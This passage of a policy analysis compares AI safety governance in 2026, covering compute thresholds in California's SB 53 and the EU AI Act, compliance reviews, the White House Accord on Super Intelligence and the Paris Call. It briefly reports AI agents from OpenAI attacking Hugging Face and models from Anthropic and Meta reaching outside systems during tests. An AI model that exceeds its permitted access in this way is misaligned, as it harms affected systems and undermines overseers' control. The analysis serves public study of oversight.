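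If Anthropic counts computation the way the law does, those models are not "frontier models" in California, however capable they are. The company can still be a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far more than the required $500 million and it needs only one model above the computation threshold, or one in training that it intends to take above it. It would then have to publish and follow a framework, and could not mislead the public about whether it was doing so.

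Some of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models. The law requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not legally have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold. The framework and the summaries of risks from internal use also have to cover only frontier models. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving other models but does not require it. Anthropic can keep publishing the same information voluntarily, as it did before the law, but a company in the same position could stop.

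The law counts the computation used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The AI Act's preamble also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. The table applies both laws to hypothetical models.

| Invented model | California: more than 10<sup>26</sup> | EU: presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> |
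|---|---|---|
| One training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Covered | Covered |
| A run of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, then 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning | Covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Covered |
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total | Not covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, using training data that a larger model spent 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations generating | Not covered | Covered, because the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

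The second row shows why Kaplan's statement does not settle any particular model's legal position. A developer that leaves out computation from some of its reinforcement learning, or from an earlier model it built on, could report a total below the threshold when the legal total is above it.

Greater efficiency will widen the gap. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach the same capability. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but it would fall far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

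The EU is better protected because its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate a capable model below it or change the figure without a new act of parliament. The Seoul commitments also avoid the problem, because their definition of frontier AI changes as the technology advances, but that definition leaves more room to argue about which models it covers.

Computation is still useful as a first test, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But California was wrong to make it the only test of whether a model counts as frontier. The revenue test adds a second gap, since a start-up with little income could train a very dangerous model and have to provide only a basic transparency report and incident reports.

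### Terms the laws put off

California's legislators knew that their definitions might go out of date. They wrote in SB 53 that smaller or less advanced developers may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". According to the Assembly's analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on whom the law should cover. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition directly, and another that would have required outside audits.

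Ziosi and colleagues list other questions that California still has to answer as it carries out the law, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. New York delegated some details of its law to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

In Europe, companies can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard, a technical specification from the EU's official standards bodies, replaces it, so the code serves as the default term. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, had no such default. When the standards for those rules ran late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not propose to delay the duties for models with systemic risk.

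SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency set new computation thresholds from 2027, and the original definition would have stayed in use if the agency missed that date, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. SB 53 also uses a fixed threshold, 10<sup>26</sup>, but gives no agency the power to replace it, so changing it would take another law.

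## What makes a deferred term more likely to be settled and kept?

Parties that leave a term open can make it more likely to be settled and kept by adding some ordinary measures to their agreement. Deliverables with deadlines, named drafters, default terms and permanent secretariats help to get the term written. Outside reviewers, scheduled reviews and stated consequences matter more once it exists. Any of these measures can fail, and only a few appear in each of the two main AI safety agreements of autumn 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

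### A date, a drafter and a default

A dated deliverable, meaning a particular document due on a particular day, works because anyone can see whether the document has arrived. That is how outsiders knew that Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline. It fails if the parties never agree on what they have to produce. The members of the World Trade Organization had a deadline for safeguards but disagreed about whether they had to produce any, so they extended the deadline.

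The parties can also deliver something useless on time. IBM, for example, answered the Seoul pledge with a summary of practices it already had. Requiring every framework to include a few specific items, such as at least one limit and the test for it, would make this harder. Intermediate deadlines also help. If the ministers in Seoul had asked for an outline by September 2024 and a full draft by December, it would have been clear by the autumn that nobody was writing one.

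Naming a drafter keeps signatories from each waiting for the others to start. Independent experts can write quickly, but governments may ignore a text they had no part in. Diplomats have a better sense of what their governments will accept, but may take years to agree on a text. The EU combined the two approaches for its Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission could have imposed its own rules if they had failed. However, a drafter can't make governments agree. In 2001, the chairman of the biological weapons talks produced a text but couldn't get the consent needed to adopt it.

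A default term creates pressure to negotiate only if the parties that could block an agreement dislike the default. If governments provisionally barred the release of any model that gives untrained people measurable help with making a nerve agent, developers would probably find the rule too strict, since even a small improvement over a search engine would count. They would then urge their governments to negotiate a better definition. If no limit applied in the meantime, they could wait indefinitely.

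A strict default is hard to adopt because the developers and governments it is meant to pressure must first agree to it. If the talks then fail, everyone is left with a rule that nobody thought was right. A milder default, such as the interim thresholds the Centre for Future Generations proposed before the Paris summit, is easier to adopt but puts less pressure on anyone. Either kind must stay in force until the parties replace it.

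### A permanent secretariat

A secretariat could keep a public list of each summit's commitments, ask the responsible governments for overdue work, circulate drafts and put unfinished business on the next host's agenda. No one had these tasks between Seoul and Paris. A modest version would combine the small core team that Velasco and colleagues proposed with joint planning by three successive hosts.

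Funding the secretariat is a minor obstacle. If ten staff cost €150,000 each per year, which is probably a high guess, the 28 signatories of the Seoul Ministerial Statement could pay for them with about €54,000 each a year. Hosts' loss of control is a larger obstacle, since a host that inherits a fixed agenda may put less effort into its summit. Governments would also have to agree on who appoints the staff and where they work, and countries that distrust the early summits' focus on severe risks might suspect the secretariat of trying to restore it.

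A secretariat can remind governments of a promise but can't make them want to keep it, as the WTO's experience with safeguards suggests. The case for a secretariat is therefore strongest when governments have neglected a promise rather than opposed it. That seems partly true of the thresholds, since no government publicly opposed them before Paris.

A much more ambitious proposal is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests building it in steps from the network of AI safety institutes and the summits. The institutes would first test frontier models and work together more closely. Governments would then use the summits to develop safeguards, and the agency would monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the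 benefits of AI, to give countries without leading developers a reason to join.

The proposal offers countries a stronger incentive than anything in the summit texts. Under a companion treaty, countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This resembles the nuclear rule that made it hard to buy a reactor without safeguards. It could work because very few companies can make such chips.

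But the countries that control the chips would have to agree to use them this way, and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. The plan also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. It concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the plan's marker of frontier training. Even its supporters expect such institutions to take years or decades to build.

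### Outside compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) would rather start with the companies. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, they propose that an independent organisation regularly assess whether a company is following its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper suggests METR as a possible reviewer, and METR employed at least one of the contributors, so the proposal is not entirely disinterested.

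Staff tend to work more carefully when they expect a review, and an outside reviewer may notice lapses that the company has missed. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, although Homewood and colleagues also warn that others may censor themselves. The board of directors would also learn more about what the company is doing.

Credible evidence of compliance would help the Seoul pledge most by reassuring competitors. Several companies' frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones. A company that could see its rivals were complying would have less reason to use such an exception, and a weaker excuse for doing so.

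Three versions of the review differ in how much the company reveals and what it does about a bad result.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is organised | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Day-to-day operations and technical systems as well |
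| Standard | The framework as written | A light set of specific checks | A full set of specific checks |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| After a bad result | No delay to any work | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in the key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

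The choice of standard matters because a reviewer who used OpenAI's framework as written would have run into the same ambiguity that divided the company and its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. In stricter versions of the review, the company and the reviewer first turn each promise into a yes-or-no check, so the company has to decide what it meant before it has a model waiting for release.

#### Costs and objections

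Reviews cost money and take up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers. Fees rise with the length of the work, and some costs are the same however narrow the review is, so a small developer may be unable to afford even a modest one. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving lawyers early and starting with a simpler review, but they don't suggest who should pay if a company can't.

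Security is a more serious objection. A reviewer might see how a company protects its model weights, and could leak that information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count includes third parties other than reviewers. Banks and cloud providers already let outsiders inspect very sensitive systems. Companies can vet reviewers as they vet staff, log every file the reviewers open, and show them the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. A review may also find weaknesses the company can fix.

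A favourable compliance review can also mislead the public, because a company could follow its framework perfectly and still leave the risk too high. A company that promises only to "consider" safeguards could pass every such review. To learn that the promise was too weak, the public would need a separate review of the framework's adequacy, and the reviewer would need an outside standard for how much risk is acceptable. The governments' missing thresholds could have been that standard.

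### Scheduled reviews and stated consequences

A scheduled review commits the parties to revisit a term on a set date or after a set event. This makes a first limit easier to accept, because the parties don't have to get it right for ever, and it gives critics regular chances to present new evidence. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used such reviews to go from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to phase them out.

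Reviews can also weaken a limit. Google DeepMind and xAI both removed precise terms when they updated their frameworks, and a company under commercial pressure may use each revision to seek a looser limit. One remedy is to keep the old limit in force until an outside body approves the new one. Another is to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen, though this would be unfair if the original limit turned out to be much too strict.

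Reviews are hard to schedule in AI because models change so quickly. A company that releases a new model every two months would release about six between annual reviews. Reviews before each major release would catch more but could be rushed, a problem that led Anthropic to space out its own full assessments. A reasonable compromise would be an annual review, plus an extra one when a model reaches a new level of capability.

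An agreement that defers a term contains two promises, to write the term and then to keep it, and breaking either one needs a consequence. If the term is not written on time, a default term can serve as the consequence, provided the late party dislikes it. For breaking the term once it exists, companies find it easiest to accept a consequence that follows directly from the fault, such as delaying a release until they have added a safeguard that a reviewer found missing. This is also easier to apply than a huge fine, which officials may hesitate to impose for a first offence.

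Consequences can backfire, too. Penalties like California's give companies a reason to write weaker frameworks, but a minimum standard that every company has to meet removes that incentive. Harsh penalties may also discourage people from cooperating or admitting mistakes, though protecting those who promptly report their own faults would reduce this problem.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in the December announcement) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police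 themselves.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
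2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer is firmer than the Seoul pledge, which required companies to assess risks during training only "as appropriate". It also covers accidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during tests. But the reports in all four layers go to people inside the company, so the public and the government might not hear about the next accident.

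#### Dates at last, but whose standards?

The companies set no deadlines in September. They added some on 3 December after meeting the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, based on a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
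|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap with dates for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and "aim" for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance |

The task force and the companies supplied the missing dates in only about nine weeks. This is some evidence that it helps to have a body that keeps meeting after the signing, although one government and six companies have far less to reconcile than 27 countries and the EU.

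The commitments with dates also vary in how much they require. Anyone will be able to check on 1 January whether a company has announced a roadmap, but the roadmap may itself put off the controls until later. No deadline applies to finishing the auditor's work, as Stan points out, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and give it nothing to audit for a year. It could also skip the board meeting without breaking its word, because it promised only to "aim" for one.

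The companies will write the standards. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each will have its own, though the six also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. No published part of the agreement gives an outsider the job of drafting the standards or the power to reject weak ones. The auditor doesn't fill this gap, because it only checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review rather than a review of adequacy, and even the minimalist version of a compliance review they describe could meet the audit requirement.

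If a control doesn't work, the internal team and the board committee are supposed to make sure somebody fixes it. But the accord states no consequence for a company that never hires an auditor or ignores what the auditor finds. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor might still be sued under existing law for misleading people, as OpenAI now is in California over other claims about its safeguards.

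#### "A start", or a loophole?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the promise of independent audits but objects that the signatories didn't define who may carry them out, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls, or ask for a narrow audit that leaves out the main dangers, and customers might still take a good result as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods and disclosure of their commercial ties to the company. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but the wording of the promise clearly leaves these points undefined.

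Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Supporters see the accord as a first step that fierce competitors could all take. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and denied that it was the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Their argument has some force, because Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and xAI signed only one chapter of it. The signatories also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but they left this term open too. They did not say what would show that the time had come, or set a date for discussing it.

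### The Paris Call

France gathered governments, companies and researchers on 9 November 2026 to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people joined, many by video. In the text published on the French presidency's website (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), the signatories cite the Seoul company commitments as part of the groundwork for their cooperation, but don't mention the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul the day after those commitments.

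**The first commitment** is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. That would be very useful, because readers can't easily compare the companies' results now. But the signatories don't name anyone to write the framework or set a date for it. They recognise that an existing network of public testing bodies "can play" a role in making results comparable, but don't ask it to do anything specific. They also don't settle who decides which findings are sensitive.

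In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This delegates the standards to national authorities. The promise has real content in the EU, where the Commission can enforce the AI Act, but it requires nothing in a country that has no such standards.

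Developers, in turn, commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting evaluation by qualified outsiders, with two qualifications: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that doesn't want an evaluator to see its model before release could argue that early access was inappropriate, that it was out of proportion to the risk, or that the company had never given it before. A single "as appropriate" helped Google in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and this commitment contains more qualifications that a company could cite.

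The promise on shutdowns is firmer. Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. The chair's summary of the Bletchley summit had suggested something similar for AI in critical infrastructure. However, developers don't promise to use these mechanisms at any particular point, and there is no agreed threshold for when they should.

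On other subjects, the signatories "acknowledge" or "recognize" a problem without promising to solve it. Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Governments recognize the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The third commitment is to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. The signatories call rapid alerts "essential", but they only recognise the value of strengthening their existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They have therefore deferred deciding whether to have a mechanism at all, as well as how to design it, and have set no date for the decision. The clearest duty in this part belongs to governments, which commit to offering confidential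 channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks.

#### Who signed?

Nine governments and nine companies signed, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

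Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, instead counts six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the company Sakana AI. The Dutch list is more reliable because it comes from a government that signed, but it gives no reason for Sakana AI's absence. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

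Mistral's signature shows how little a new pledge requires of a company, since in June 2026 Mistral had still not delivered the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

#### Does it lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and adds that the call contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is accurate, because a signatory that did nothing for five years would miss no deadline and face no stated penalty.

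President Macron's summary of the agreement was stronger than its text, as was the British announcement of the Seoul thresholds. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, Macron wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: assessing risks better, both independently and publicly; sharing alerts about serious incidents; and making developers take responsibility. But the text makes independent evaluation conditional and leaves sensitive findings unpublished.

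LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, is among the research groups that support the Call. The signatories argue that no country or company can manage these risks alone, and say they are laying "the necessary foundations" for safe adoption. The Call is also one of the few texts that governments and leading developers have signed together, and it returns loss of control and dangerous misuse to the agenda after the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations dropped them. These are fair arguments for the Call as a statement of priorities, but it will be useful as a foundation only if someone does the follow-up work, and the signatories have not named who will.

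### Side by side

| Part | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each of six named companies | Governments, researchers and developers, often jointly |
| What | Four layers of controls and audits, with no limit on risk | A common framework, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and information sharing, with no limit on risk |
| Measured how | By the company's own minimum standards | By common standards still to be written, or national ones where they exist |
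| By when | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, with no date for finished audits | Open |
| Judged by whom | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee | National authorities where they have standards, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| With what consequence | The company fixes the problems found; none for breaking the accord | None stated |

The accord is more likely to produce something soon, because each company knows what it must deliver and by when. The Paris Call would give outsiders something more valuable, results they can compare and standards that a public authority oversees, but its signatories have few of the mechanisms needed to achieve this. They could add several without renegotiating the text. One government could offer to draft the evaluation framework, the existing network of testing bodies could take on the standard format, and the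 signatories could agree to publish both by the Geneva summit in June 2027.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements. If one of them publishes its auditor's findings in the format the Paris signatories have in mind, it will go further than either text clearly requires and make it more awkward for the others to publish less.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That deadline would fall about five months after the Geneva summit. Governments don't have to take part, and the United States has already rejected global governance of AI, so the deadline will have little effect unless a group of willing countries adopts it and appoints someone to write the first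 draft.
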